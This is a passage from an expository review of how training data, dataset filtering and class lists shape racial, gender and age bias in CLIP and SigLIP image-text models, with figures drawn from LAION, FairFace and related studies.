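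Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in this dataset. Their copy, from September 2022, held only 376 million pairs because some links no longer worked. A detector drew boxes around people, and the team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. One annotator checked the detector on 200 images and found no errors in 82.5% of them. In 10% it had boxed something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

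For gender, the team used three language models that accept images to label a sample of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They then trained a SigLIP-based classifier on 100,000 boxes where the models agreed (for the rare "mixed" label, two out of three was sometimes enough) and used it to label the rest. They made the race classifier in a similar way, but found its training pictures by searching the captions for country names and other terms related to each group.

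About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. White is the largest race category, at about 28% of boxes, roughly four times the next largest, Black. The classifier marked race as unclear in more than half of the boxes.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest that CLIP treats men as the default gender because its training data contains more men than women. Under the loss alone, this surplus would have that effect only if words such as "person" accompanied men even more often than other words do. If men outnumber women by the same margin in every word's pictures, the loss subtracts the surplus and no word moves towards men.

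The team then searched the captions for 63 crime-related words, set aside images with unclear or mixed labels, and compared each group's share of the remaining images with its share of the whole dataset.

| Group | Change in share when the caption contains a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
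| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means that the group's share is about three times its usual size. But the list of crime-related words includes "prosecution", "corruption" and "battery" as well as "thief" and "murderer". A politician's speech against corruption would count, and so would an advertisement in which someone holds a phone battery. The percentages therefore measure how often a group appears with these words, not how often captions call its members criminals. CLIP could still learn to associate the group with crime from such captions, because the loss pulls the embeddings of a caption and its picture together regardless of the person's role.

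Captions also differ in tone. A program that scores the sentiment of words rated 33% of the non-neutral captions for men as negative, compared with 21% for women. The highest figure for any racial group was 40%, for people labelled Middle Eastern.

### From captions to association scores

To connect the data with the models, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they collected the images that have the word in their caption and show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women. They then measured the word's association score in CLIP models trained on the same dataset by the OpenCLIP project, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and fitted a straight line to predict the score from the share of women.

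The usual measure of such a fit is R², the fraction of the variance in the scores that the line accounts for:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (d_c-\hat d_c)^2}{\sum_c (d_c-\bar d)^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the association score of word c, $\hat d_c$ is the line's prediction for it, and $\bar d$ is the average score. A value of 1 means the line predicts every score exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average.

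An association score depends on the images of women and men used to calculate it. R² was 0.71 with test images from LAION-400M itself and between 0.57 and 0.64 with two other collections, Phase and CausalFaces. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for a second list of 356 words, probably because it contains more general terms, such as adjectives, that captions often apply to things other than people.

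Girrbach and colleagues report that 60–70% of gender bias can be predicted from the data. This figure is an R², which measures how well the line predicts differences between words, not the share of the bias that the data causes. R² would stay the same if a model doubled all its association scores, so it does not measure whether CLIP exaggerates the pattern in its captions or reproduces it faithfully.

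The result is also a correlation, and counts from another web dataset might predict the scores almost as well, because words such as "nurse" probably appear with pictures of women across most of the web. A test on the image generator Stable Diffusion supports this possibility. Its developers trained versions 1.1 and 1.4 on parts of LAION-5B, a later collection of 5.85 billion pairs. Girrbach and colleagues entered "A picture of a" followed by each word, and generated up to 500 pictures per word to obtain 100 that showed exactly one person of recognisable gender. The counts from LAION-400M predicted the share of women in these pictures with an R² of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other, although neither version was trained on exactly that dataset.

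Some of Stable Diffusion's bias may also have come from CLIP models, which Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators use as components (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*). A stronger test of cause would be to retrain CLIP with different captions or a different balance of pictures and see whether the bias scores changed accordingly.

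### What the fit leaves unexplained

Between 29% and 43% of the variance remains unexplained. Some of this comes from measurement, since changing only the test images moved R² by up to 14 percentage points. Counts for rare words are also unreliable. If a word has 100 usable captions, half of them with women, the standard error of that share is 5 percentage points.

Girrbach and colleagues mention several other possible causes. A word can pick up an association through another word. If "ward" often appears in captions with "nurse", the model may associate it with women even if few of its own pictures show them. The order of the training data and the method of adjusting the weights may also strengthen some associations more than others. The relationship may also be curved, because the ideal solution of the loss would make the association follow the logarithm of the ratio of women to men, but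 curved fits raised R² by only one to three points. The remainder could be amplification by the model, which nobody has yet separated from the other causes.

The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who are not White. Black people account for roughly 7% of all boxes, so only about seven of 100 boxes for a typical word would show a Black person, and other non-White groups would appear even less often. The crime-word count avoids this problem by pooling 63 words. It shows that the captions are skewed by race. This skew plausibly contributes to the crime labels that CLIP gives to faces, but that link has not been measured.

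### Is the argument circular?

Girrbach and colleagues built their classifiers on SigLIP, which was itself trained on web captions. If a classifier labelled a blurred figure "female" because the person wore a nurse's uniform, the count of women under "nurse" would partly reflect SigLIP's own stereotype. A CLIP model with the same stereotype would then appear to follow the data more closely than it does.

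This does happen to some extent. The classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. But its disagreements with the human annotators about gender were over people they had marked as unclear or mixed, not women it had mistaken for men. The fit was also still good on Phase, one of the test image collections, which has human labels. The circularity therefore probably inflates R² only slightly for gender.

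The race labels are more doubtful. The classifier was trained on pictures whose captions named particular countries and cultures, so it may have learned typical settings as well as faces. If it labels people in news photographs as Middle Eastern because the scene shows war, the figure of +206% is too high. Agreement with human annotators would not reveal this error if the annotators relied on the same cues.

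### WordNet and Flickr in CLIP's training data

Radford and colleagues trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch rather than starting from a network trained on ImageNet, but they drew on existing sources of words to build its dataset. They searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. According to a footnote, these queries were words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, common two-word phrases, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and every WordNet entry not already on the list.

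OpenAI did not publish its list of queries, but *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2023) rebuilt it from this description. WordNet supplied 86,654 of the rebuilt list's 500,000 entries, or 17%. Some of WordNet's slurs were probably among OpenAI's queries too.

OpenAI used queries only to decide which pairs to include, and each picture kept its web caption, whereas in 80 Million Tiny Images the search term became the picture's label. A slur on the query list could bring in both pages that use it and pages that discuss or condemn it. Many offensive words would also have entered the list through Wikipedia, so leaving out WordNet might have changed little.

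OpenAI included at most about 20,000 image-text pairs per query. In the collection of 1.6 billion pairs that Xu and colleagues searched, only 16,000 queries had more matches than that, but they accounted for 94.5% of all matches. The word "photo" alone had 54 million. The limit removes most matches for very common words but none for rare ones. If a slur had fewer than 20,000 matches, the procedure would have kept them all and given the word a larger share of the training data than it has on the web. Xu and colleagues found that the limit improves accuracy, but they did not measure its effect on social associations.

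Radford and colleagues say that CLIP's training data includes a filtered part of YFCC100M, an older collection of 100 million photographs. But they call the training pairs "unfiltered and uncurated" and blame them for many of the model's social biases. This description fits the content of the captions better than the way OpenAI chose them.

### Choosing training pairs with CLIP

The makers of later datasets used an older model, OpenAI's CLIP, to decide what to include. To build *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) extracted images and alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed duplicates, very small image files and very short texts. They then used CLIP to calculate the cosine similarity between each image and its text, and dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they had chosen by looking at examples. They also used CLIP embeddings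 to filter out illegal content.

The CLIP filter removes many useless captions, such as file names and text that belongs to another picture, but it can also remove accurate captions that conflict with CLIP's associations. Suppose two photographs are captioned "a doctor at work", and CLIP gives the one of a man a similarity of 0.31 and the one of a woman 0.29. A cutoff between those scores would keep the man and remove the woman. In the remaining data, "doctor" would appear with men more often than it does on the web, and the contrastive loss would train a new model to associate the two. A stereotype could therefore pass from CLIP to the new model through the filtered data, without anyone copying CLIP's weights.

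Xu and colleagues describe filtering data with CLIP as a form of distillation, which transfers what one model has learned to another. Partly to avoid this, they built the MetaCLIP dataset using only word matching and a limit on the number of examples per word.

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) note in *Data Filtering Networks* that most large public image-text datasets depend on OpenAI's CLIP. Two of these datasets also use ImageNet. For *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) started with the 12.8 billion image-text pairs in CommonPool and kept the 30% whose image and text were most similar according to CLIP. They also used CLIP embeddings to sort the images into 100,000 clusters, and kept only the clusters that were nearest to at least one ImageNet training image. The 1.4 billion pairs that passed both tests became DataComp-1B. The choices of ImageNet's makers therefore helped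 determine which web images a CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B would learn from.

Fang and colleagues trained a separate model to filter the data. They started with the weights of OpenAI's CLIP, trained the model on 357 million image-text pairs whose captions people had checked, and then trained it further on ImageNet and two smaller collections of captioned photographs. They used it to select the best-scoring 15% of CommonPool and called the resulting dataset DFN-2B. They also showed that a good filter can be trained from scratch on public data, without OpenAI's model.

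The older method is still used as a baseline. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) compares filtering rules written by an AI coding agent with the rule of keeping the top 30% by CLIP score. Both approaches are meant to produce a high average score on 38 tests of classification and image search.

### Whom the filter removes

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) measured how CLIP filtering affects which people are represented in a dataset. The study applied the 30% rule to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and calculated each group's pass rate, the share of its pairs that survived. Pairs whose captions contained words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" had much lower pass rates than pairs with other identity words.

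The gender and age figures come from about 11,000 images in which Amazon's face-analysis service detected exactly one face, out of 100,000 it processed. There were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, because the pass rate for men was 3.8 percentage points higher. Among people under 20, girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, but above that age men passed more often.

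Amazon's service makes mistakes, so Hong and colleagues repeated the test by comparing each face's CLIP embedding with those of portraits from the Chicago Face Database. Of 2,444 images of women, 608 passed (25%), compared with 847 of 3,070 images of men (28%). Images of men outnumbered images of women by 26% overall and by 39% among those that passed. The difference between men and women was in the same direction with both methods, but its size differed.

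The words in a caption also affected filtering. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" helped captions about women more than captions about men, while "technology", "career" and "person" helped captions about men more. One would expect this if the filter favours pairs that fit CLIP's stereotypes.

Images that the embedding method classed as Asian passed the filter least often, followed by those classed as White, Latino and Black, so the filter did not consistently remove minorities at a higher rate. Black men passed at a rate of 35% and Black women at 29%. A high pass rate is not necessarily good, because it means only that CLIP scored the caption as a good match for the image, and the caption may be demeaning.

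Hong and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's associations may not cause every difference. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text, text that would pass any sensible filter. Language also plays a part. CLIP had learned mainly from English, and English captions passed at 48%, the highest rate of any language.

### Do filtered datasets produce more biased models?

Hong and colleagues studied the dataset but did not train models on it. The best evidence on trained models comes from Ghate and colleagues, who ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. Each test measures whether a model places one group, such as White people, closer to pleasant words or images than another group, such as Black people. They then used a regression to estimate the separate effects of the training data, the network's design and its size on the results. Only the training data had a statistically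 significant effect.

The table gives estimates for several families of datasets. Each number is the difference, in standard deviations, between the association in models trained on those datasets and the association in models trained on CC12M. CC12M contains 12 million pairs, and its makers replaced people's names with the word "person".

| Training data | Older material used to choose the pairs | Difference from CC12M |
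|---|---|---|
| DFN | A filter built from CLIP and further trained on ImageNet | +0.608 |
| DataComp | CLIP scores and, for DataComp-1B, ImageNet pictures | +0.360 |
| OpenAI's dataset | A query list that includes WordNet | +0.351 |
| LAION | CLIP scores | +0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | A rebuilt version of OpenAI's query list | +0.314 |

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance, especially with a neural network, tends to go with more bias. The DFN figure supports this, but the other four figures are close together. If CLIP filtering by itself added much bias, LAION's figure should be well above those for MetaCLIP and OpenAI's dataset, neither of which was filtered with a model, but it isn't.

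Even the DFN figure is hard to interpret as social bias. Eight of the 26 tests don't involve people. They measure whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more strongly than insects, or musical instruments more strongly than weapons. More capable models scored higher on these tests, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. The regression combined them with the tests on race, gender and age, so DFN models may score high partly because they have learned more about flowers and weapons. Separate estimates for the tests on people would help settle this.

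### Captions written by other models

A developer can also replace the web's captions with descriptions from a captioning model, which Gadre and colleagues proposed as a direction for future work. The contrastive loss would treat these descriptions exactly as it treats alt text. If the captioning model tended to mention hair when describing women and jobs when describing men, the new CLIP model would learn that pattern, regardless of what the original web pages contained.

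Girrbach and colleagues used the model InternVL3-8B to caption the people in LAION-400M, in order to study the dataset rather than to train CLIP. The captions had few crime words and a positive tone overall, so using them in place of alt text might remove many of the insults from a new model's training data. However, they still differed between groups. Firearms and the military were typical topics in captions for Middle Eastern men, sports were more typical of men than of women, and general topics such as ageing and pregnancy were typical of White people. These differences may come from what the photographs show, from how the captioning model describes people, or from both. To separate these causes, researchers would need to train one CLIP model on the original captions and another on the machine-written ones, using the same pictures, and compare the models' association scores.

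## What happens when the user changes the list of classes?

A user who adds or removes a class can change how often people receive demeaning labels, and which people receive them, without changing the model. In OpenAI's test on FairFace, CLIP labelled 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 as animals or criminals. When the researchers added the class "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. The pictures' similarity to the harmful words did not change, but most of the pictures were more similar to "child".

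### OpenAI's test on FairFace

Agarwal and colleagues had CLIP sort 10,000 FairFace images into 21 classes. Fourteen combined one of the seven race categories with a gender. The other seven tested for denigration: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Random sorting would have put about a third of the images in these seven harmful classes.

CLIP gave 4.9% of all the images a non-human label (confidence interval 4.6% to 5.4%). The table shows the results by race. Each image received only one label, so the last column is the sum of the two rates.

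| FairFace category | Non-human label (%) | Crime label (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 | 30.8 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 | 30.4 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 | 32.0 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 | 21.7 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Black faces received non-human labels about twice as often as Indian faces, the next highest group. The lower end of the confidence interval for Black faces, 12.6%, is well above the 7.6% rate for Indian faces. Crime labels went most often to White and Indian faces, possibly because of how the classes were worded. Combining non-human and crime labels into a single harm rate would give Black, White and Indian faces almost the same rate, and would hide the fact that nearly half of the harmful labels on Black faces compared people to animals.

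CLIP gave crime labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. People under 20 had the highest rates of crime labels, at about 18%, and of non-human labels, at about 14%. About 12% of people aged 20 to 60 received a crime label, and almost nobody over 70 did.

Summaries of the test often obscure the difference between the non-human and crime-related labels. OpenAI's text mentions the 14% non-human rate for Black faces but gives the rates of crime-related labels by race only in a table. VentureBeat's *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model* also gives the non-human rate for Black people, but then reports the rates of crime-related labels by gender and age. A reader might assume that Black faces also received the crime-related labels most often, but three other groups received them more often.

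### Adding the class "child"

All 14 ordinary classes described men or women, so none suited a small child. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added "child" as a 22nd class and repeated the test. The table gives the share of each age group that received any harmful label.

| Age | Original 21 classes (%) | With "child" added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3 | 2.3 |
| 3–9 | 35.0 | 4.3 |
| 10–19 | 29.5 | 14.7 |
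| 20–29 | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| 30–39 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| 40–49 | 18.5 | 18.2 |
| 50–59 | 19.1 | 18.6 |
| 60–69 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Over 70 | 10.4 | 9.4 |

Harmful labels became rare for children under 10 and half as common for those aged 10 to 19, a group that includes people the word "child" describes poorly. For adults, the rate fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

These figures combine non-human and crime labels, so they do not show which kind "child" replaced. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many adults CLIP labelled "child". That label is milder than "criminal", but it can demean an adult, as when Amazon's service labelled congresswomen "girl" and "kid".

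Adding "child" to the classes raised Max Skew, the largest relative gap between two groups, from 2.4 to 7.1. With the original classes, the largest gap was between ages 3 to 9 (35.0%) and people over 70 (10.4%). With "child" added, it was between people in their fifties (18.6%) and babies (2.3%). By this measure, inequality between age groups roughly tripled, but few people would call the outcome worse, because every group received fewer harmful labels than before.

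### Why one new class has this effect

A new class adds one term to the sum in the softmax's denominator and leaves the other terms as they were. If the new class receives probability q, the probability of every old class k becomes

$$P_{\text{new}}(k)=(1-q)\,P_{\text{old}}(k)$$

Adding a class shrinks all the old probabilities by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. If "suspicious person" was 1.6 times as probable as "White man" before, it still is afterwards. The label on a picture can therefore only stay the same or switch to the new class.

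Here is an invented example for a photograph of a boy, with the usual multiplication by 100:

| Class | Cosine similarity | Probability before | Probability with "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 0.220 | 36% | 10% |
| suspicious person | 0.225 | 59% | 16% |
| animal | 0.200 | 5% | 1% |
| child | 0.240 | not in the list | 73% |

Adding the class "child" changes the boy's label from "suspicious person" to "child". For a photograph of an adult, the similarity to "child" might be only 0.205. "Child" would then get 7% of the probability, and "suspicious person" would remain the top label at 55%. This explains why the new class had almost no effect for adults in OpenAI's test.

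The algebra also means that adding "child" in OpenAI's experiment could not have raised the harm rate in any age group, because "child" does not count as a harmful label. The experiment did measure the size of the fall, which depends on how often "child" fits a picture better than the harmful classes do. Conversely, adding a harmful word to a list can only raise the harm rate or leave it unchanged. Two studies with different class sets may therefore report different harm rates for the same model and pictures.

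Changing the list of classes can widen or narrow the disparity between two groups. If a model gives a harmful label to 12% of group A and 8% of group B, the skew is 0.5. If adding a harmless class lowers those rates to 9% and 3%, the skew rises to 2. A new class that fits one group's pictures better than another's reduces harmful labels more for the group it fits better.

In the example, adding "child" moves the harmful label out of first place, which hides the association from anyone who sees only the top label. But "suspicious person" still scores 16%, so software that reports every label above the 4% cut-off from the test on members of Congress would still attach it to the boy. The similarity to "child" only has to exceed 0.225 to take first place, but it would have to be about 0.257 to push "suspicious person" below 4%. An image search for "suspicious person" ranks pictures by their similarity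 to that phrase, which is still 0.225 for the boy's picture, so the picture would appear just as high in the results as before.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that class design strongly affects how a model's biases show up. Their experiment supports this for the top label, but they tested only one added class word on one model.

### Scoring each label separately

SigLIP's sigmoid function gives each image-text pair a score of its own:

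$$P(\text{match})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t\,x\cdot y+b)}}$$

Here x, y and t mean the same as in CLIP's loss, and b is a second number that the model learns. Zhai and colleagues start training with b at −10 because almost all the pairs in a batch are mismatches, so almost all the scores should be close to zero from the beginning.

This formula has no sum over classes. If t is 100 and b is −23 (again invented numbers), the boy's photograph scores 27% for "White man", 38% for "suspicious person", 5% for "animal" and 73% for "child". The scores don't have to add up to 100%, and the first three are the same whether or not "child" is in the list. A photograph of a teapot, with every similarity 0.10 lower, would score no higher than about 0.01% for any class.

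How much this matters depends on what the software does with the scores. If it reports every label above 30%, it labels the boy a "suspicious person" whether or not the list includes "child". If it reports only the label with the highest score, "child" displaces the harmful label as it does in CLIP, because the sigmoid preserves the order of the similarities. If it applies a softmax to SigLIP's similarities, which *BiCLIP* describes as typical, the scores depend on the class set again, and b cancels out.

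Sigmoid scoring is therefore more useful for auditing bias than for reducing it. It lets an auditor score "suspicious person" without choosing competing classes, but it doesn't weaken the association. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (2026) audited how contrastive vision-language models value objects in the Metropolitan Museum's collection. Its softmax results were sensitive to the number of candidate texts, and it recommends testing SigLIP next.

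### Adding one word at a time

OpenAI's test added seven harmful classes to the list at once, so its published rates do not show the effect of each word. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, added one word at a time to an ordinary list. They used FairFace with a list of its seven race categories, and UTKFace, another collection of faces, with five age classes. The 15 words they tried included insults, compliments and neutral terms such as "person". The table shows the percentage of each group that CLIP labeled with the added word.

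| Group | "criminal" | "thief" | "fraudster" | "person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 29.4 | 17.1 | 75.7 | 82.1 |
| Black | 26.9 | 29.3 | 83.0 | 91.3 |
| Indian | 2.7 | 1.5 | 44.9 | 57.8 |
| Latino | 3.6 | 1.5 | 34.8 | 42.9 |
| Child (0–12) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Teenager (13–19) | 3.7 | 1.6 | 29.1 | 17.1 |
| Young adult (20–35) | 21.1 | 7.4 | 87.3 | 73.2 |
| Middle-aged (36–60) | 23.9 | 7.2 | 95.9 | 56.4 |
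| Elderly (61 and over) | 13.7 | 3.5 | 68.9 | 39.2 |

The group with the worst result depends on the word. White faces received "criminal" slightly more often than Black faces, but Black faces received "thief" far more often than White ones. The result for "criminal" also varies by gender, which Sun and colleagues inferred with CLIP. Black men received the label more often than White men (34.9% vs. 30.3%), but Black women received it less often than White women (19.8% vs. 28.3%).

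Indian faces had one of the highest rates of crime labels in OpenAI's test, but CLIP rarely labeled them "criminal" or "thief" in Sun and colleagues' test. OpenAI's list also contained "suspicious person", which Sun and colleagues did not try. That class may explain the difference, but the ordinary classes also differed, and the version of CLIP may have too. A statement such as "CLIP labels White people as criminals most often" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the classes used.

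The results by age fit the "child" experiment. This list contained "child" from the start, and CLIP labelled only 0.1% of children "criminal". Teenagers also had their own class, and their rate was 3.7%. But grammar may have lowered the rates for both groups. The prompt template was "a photo of a {class}", which makes a natural caption with "child" or "teenager" and an odd one with "middle aged" or "elderly". A harmful noun was probably more likely to outscore the odd captions.

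Sun and colleagues also tested photographs of people at work, with ten occupations as the ordinary classes. "Fraudster" was the top match for most of the adult faces in UTKFace, but for only 0.7% of firefighters and 1.9% of doctors. It was still the top match for 24.4% of waiters. A firefighter's helmet and uniform match "firefighter" so well that a harmful word is unlikely to score higher, whereas a waiter's clothes are less distinctive. How often an insult is the top match therefore depends on how well the best ordinary class describes the picture.

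The last column suggests that adding the word "person" could do for many adults what "child" did for children. "Person" scored higher than all seven race classes for 82.1% of White faces and 91.3% of Black faces. It might also score higher than "criminal" for many of them, but Sun and colleagues never put the two words in the same list. It would probably protect some groups less than others, since it scored highest for only 42.9% of Latino faces. A user sorting the pictures by age or race would also find most of the adults classed as "person".

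### Adding "people" and "face" to ImageNet's classes

Researchers at Meta have tried a similar addition on a much longer list, ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes. These include hundreds of animals but only three kinds of people, so a classifier that uses them has almost no correct answer for a portrait. In *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022) proposed a test that counts "face" and "people" as correct labels, and used it on models with fixed lists of labels. In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024) then applied the idea to CLIP by adding the two words to the 1,000 classes.

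Hazirbas and colleagues used pictures from Casual Conversations, two sets of videos in which the participants stated their own age and gender, and skin tone was labelled by appearance. They counted 20 classes as harmful: 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach". They called the result for a face harmful if at least three of its five most probable labels were on this list.

Harmful results were common despite the two new classes. One CLIP model produced them for 57.5% of cisgender women, 39.8% of non-binary people and 27.5% of cisgender men. The difference by skin tone was larger, with harmful results for 72.9% of faces with the darkest of six skin types and 21.6% of those with lighter skin. For 245 of the 5,566 people in the newer set, the result was harmful in all of their videos, so a single awkward pose or dim lighting is unlikely to be the cause.

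These results don't contradict the "child" experiment, because the two studies counted different things. Even if "people" and "face" took the first two places for every picture, three monkey labels in the remaining places would still make the result count as harmful. The rule measures the labels below the top one, where, according to the algebra, the old associations remain.

The list itself probably raised the overall rates. After the two words for humans, the closest matches for a face among 1,000 classes of animals and objects may well be other primates, and the list included 18 of them. This explains the high rates better than it explains the gap between darker and lighter skin, since the list was the same for everyone.

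Both the class set and the counting rule thus affect the reported bias. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023) notes that earlier comparisons of CLIP's performance across groups included little discussion of how the assessment method affects the disparities.

### Longer lists and close competitors

Adding a class can correct a bad label, but it can also cause new errors if the class is badly chosen. Radford and colleagues saw this in a test on 515 images from surveillance cameras. They wrote at least six captions for CLIP to choose from, and it picked the right one for 91.8% of the images. They then added a caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" when the car was white. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption for 40.7% of the images. The new caption therefore accounts for the whole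 drop of 40.7 percentage points, as one would expect if adding a class can only leave a label unchanged or move it to the new class.

In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) systematically studied the effect of longer lists. They divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into 20 groups of five. One CLIP model identified insects with 81.2% accuracy when the list contained only the five insect classes. When the other 95 classes were added, its accuracy on the same pictures fell to 57.0%. For flowers, accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point on average, because few of the other classes resemble flowers.

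The number of classes therefore matters less than how similar they are to the images. Ren and colleagues found that three class names, chosen to be as harmful as possible, were enough to severely reduce accuracy. They attribute this to the correct description often being only slightly more similar to the image than the next closest one.

Small margins matter for denigration too. A word that happens to be fairly similar to faces in general can become the label for a large share of portraits, as "fraudster" did in the tests by Sun and colleagues. CLIP gave that label to 95.9% of the middle-aged faces, but gave "liar" to only 12.5% of them. A user could not predict this difference from the words alone, since "liar" seems just as plausible an insult.

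### Does a "none of these" class help?

Adding the class "none of these" is unlikely to prevent bad labels. CLIP compares the phrase with the picture as it does any other class, rather than treating it as an instruction to reject the others. Web captions rarely describe what a picture does not show, so there is little reason to expect the phrase's embedding to be close to those of pictures that fit no other class.

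Suppose the user adds a class whose similarity is about the same for every picture, say 0.21. It then sets a minimum score, because it wins whenever all the other classes are below 0.21. In the example of the boy, "suspicious person" would still beat it with 0.225. A class with a similarity of 0.23 would remove that label, but also every correct label that scored less than 0.23.

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues measured this trade-off on objects. They classified 50,000 ImageNet pictures twice, once with all 1,000 classes and once with the correct class removed, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. They then added random strings of letters such as "braxl" as extra classes and counted a picture as rejected if it matched one of them.

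| Model and extra classes | Wrong answers when the correct class is missing | Accuracy when it is present (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, none | 50,000 | 62.1 |
| CLIP, 500 random strings | 41,428 | 59.9 |
| CLIP, 2,500 random strings | 35,092 | 57.3 |
| SigLIP, none | 50,000 | 75.7 |
| SigLIP, 2,500 random strings | 26,110 | 69.0 |

With 2,500 random strings added as classes, CLIP still gave a wrong label to 70% of the pictures that had no correct label, and its accuracy fell by almost five points. For some models, the strings mainly caught errors that the model had already scored as uncertain. When Miller and colleagues instead added related nouns from WordNet, the models became worse both at naming objects and at recognising when no class fitted.

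The alternative is to give no label when the best score is low. Miller and colleagues set the threshold so that CLIP kept 95% of its correct answers. Only 46.2% of the answers above the threshold were correct, and the rest came from pictures whose class was missing from the list. A threshold on the raw cosine similarity did slightly worse, at 42.5%. SigLIP scores each class separately and can in principle reject them all, but still only 52.1% of its accepted answers were correct.

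These tests used objects rather than demeaning labels for people, and a threshold may work better against labels that a model assigns with little confidence. Goyal and colleagues found that a low threshold removed almost all harmful labels from portraits for some of their models, mainly those trained on unlabelled images, while other models needed a higher one. They describe a trade-off between risk and coverage, because a higher threshold prevents more bad labels but leaves more pictures unlabelled. They leave the choice of threshold to the people who know the application. If low scores occur mostly on pictures of one group, a threshold gives that group fewer bad labels but also a poorer service, because more of its pictures go unlabelled.

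## How much does the wording of a class matter?

Rewording a class can change CLIP's labels as much as adding a class. Given a choice between "a photo of a person" and captions such as "a photo of a Black person", CLIP picked "person" for at most 5.0% of Black faces. Sun and colleagues used a different template on the same collection, and CLIP picked "person" for 91.3% of Black faces. Agarwal and colleagues had warned that results like theirs depend on each class's exact wording as well as on which classes are listed, but their own FairFace experiment varied only the list.

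### "Person" and "White person"

In linguistics, a marked word carries an extra sign that its counterpart lacks, such as the "-ess" in "lioness". The unmarked word, "lion", also names the species. In image labelling, markedness is the tendency to name one group's race or gender explicitly while labelling another group simply "person".

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested CLIP for this tendency on the 86,744 training images of FairFace. They compared each image with "a photo of a person" and with seven captions of the form "a photo of a [race] person", and counted the image as unmarked if "a photo of a person" had the highest similarity. They did the same with two captions that named a gender and nine that named an age range. To keep the groups equal in size, they removed images at random from the larger ones, repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the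 results.

| Captions competing with "person" | Group | "Person" ranked highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven races | White | 47.9 |
| | Middle Eastern | just under 17 |
| | Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, Latino | 5.0 or less |
| Two genders | Men | 26.7 |
| | Women | 15.2 |
| Nine age ranges | 30–39 | 57.9 |
| | Over 70 | 6.7 |
| | Under 10 | less than 1 |

The percentages for race, gender and age are not comparable, because "person" competed with seven race captions, two gender captions and nine age captions. Groups scored against the same captions can be compared, and some of the gaps between them widen when attributes are combined. "Person" beat the race captions for at least 40% of White men in every age range, but for fewer than 15% of Black women in any age range. In CLIP, age captions also start to beat "person" at a younger age for women than for men. Among people in their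 fifties, "person" beat the age captions for 47.4% of men and 25.3% of women.

A second measurement used no captions. Wolfe and Caliskan calculated each group's self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between all pairs of its n images:

$$s(G)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

White faces had the lowest value of the seven race categories (0.573) and Indian faces the highest (0.626). The value was 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women. Wolfe and Caliskan take a high value as a sign that the image encoder gives more weight to what the group has in common. But the photographs may explain part of the difference. Kärkkäinen and Joo stopped collecting pictures from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces, so the groups come from different countries. Pictures from one country may share lighting, clothes or camera styles.

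*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) repeated the caption test in a simpler form, comparing "person" with only the caption for the face's own group. It reports that "person" scored higher than "White person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of White faces in three collections. The preference for "person" therefore appears in more than one set of pictures, but its size depends on the set.

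The likely source is how people write captions, since they tend to mention race when they find it noteworthy. "White person" would be a weak label if the phrase appeared only slightly more often with pictures of White people than with other pictures. This could happen if "white" in captions mostly describes shirts, walls and backgrounds, although "black" is a colour word too. Rarity alone would not make the label weak, because the ideal solution of the contrastive loss corrects for how common a caption is.

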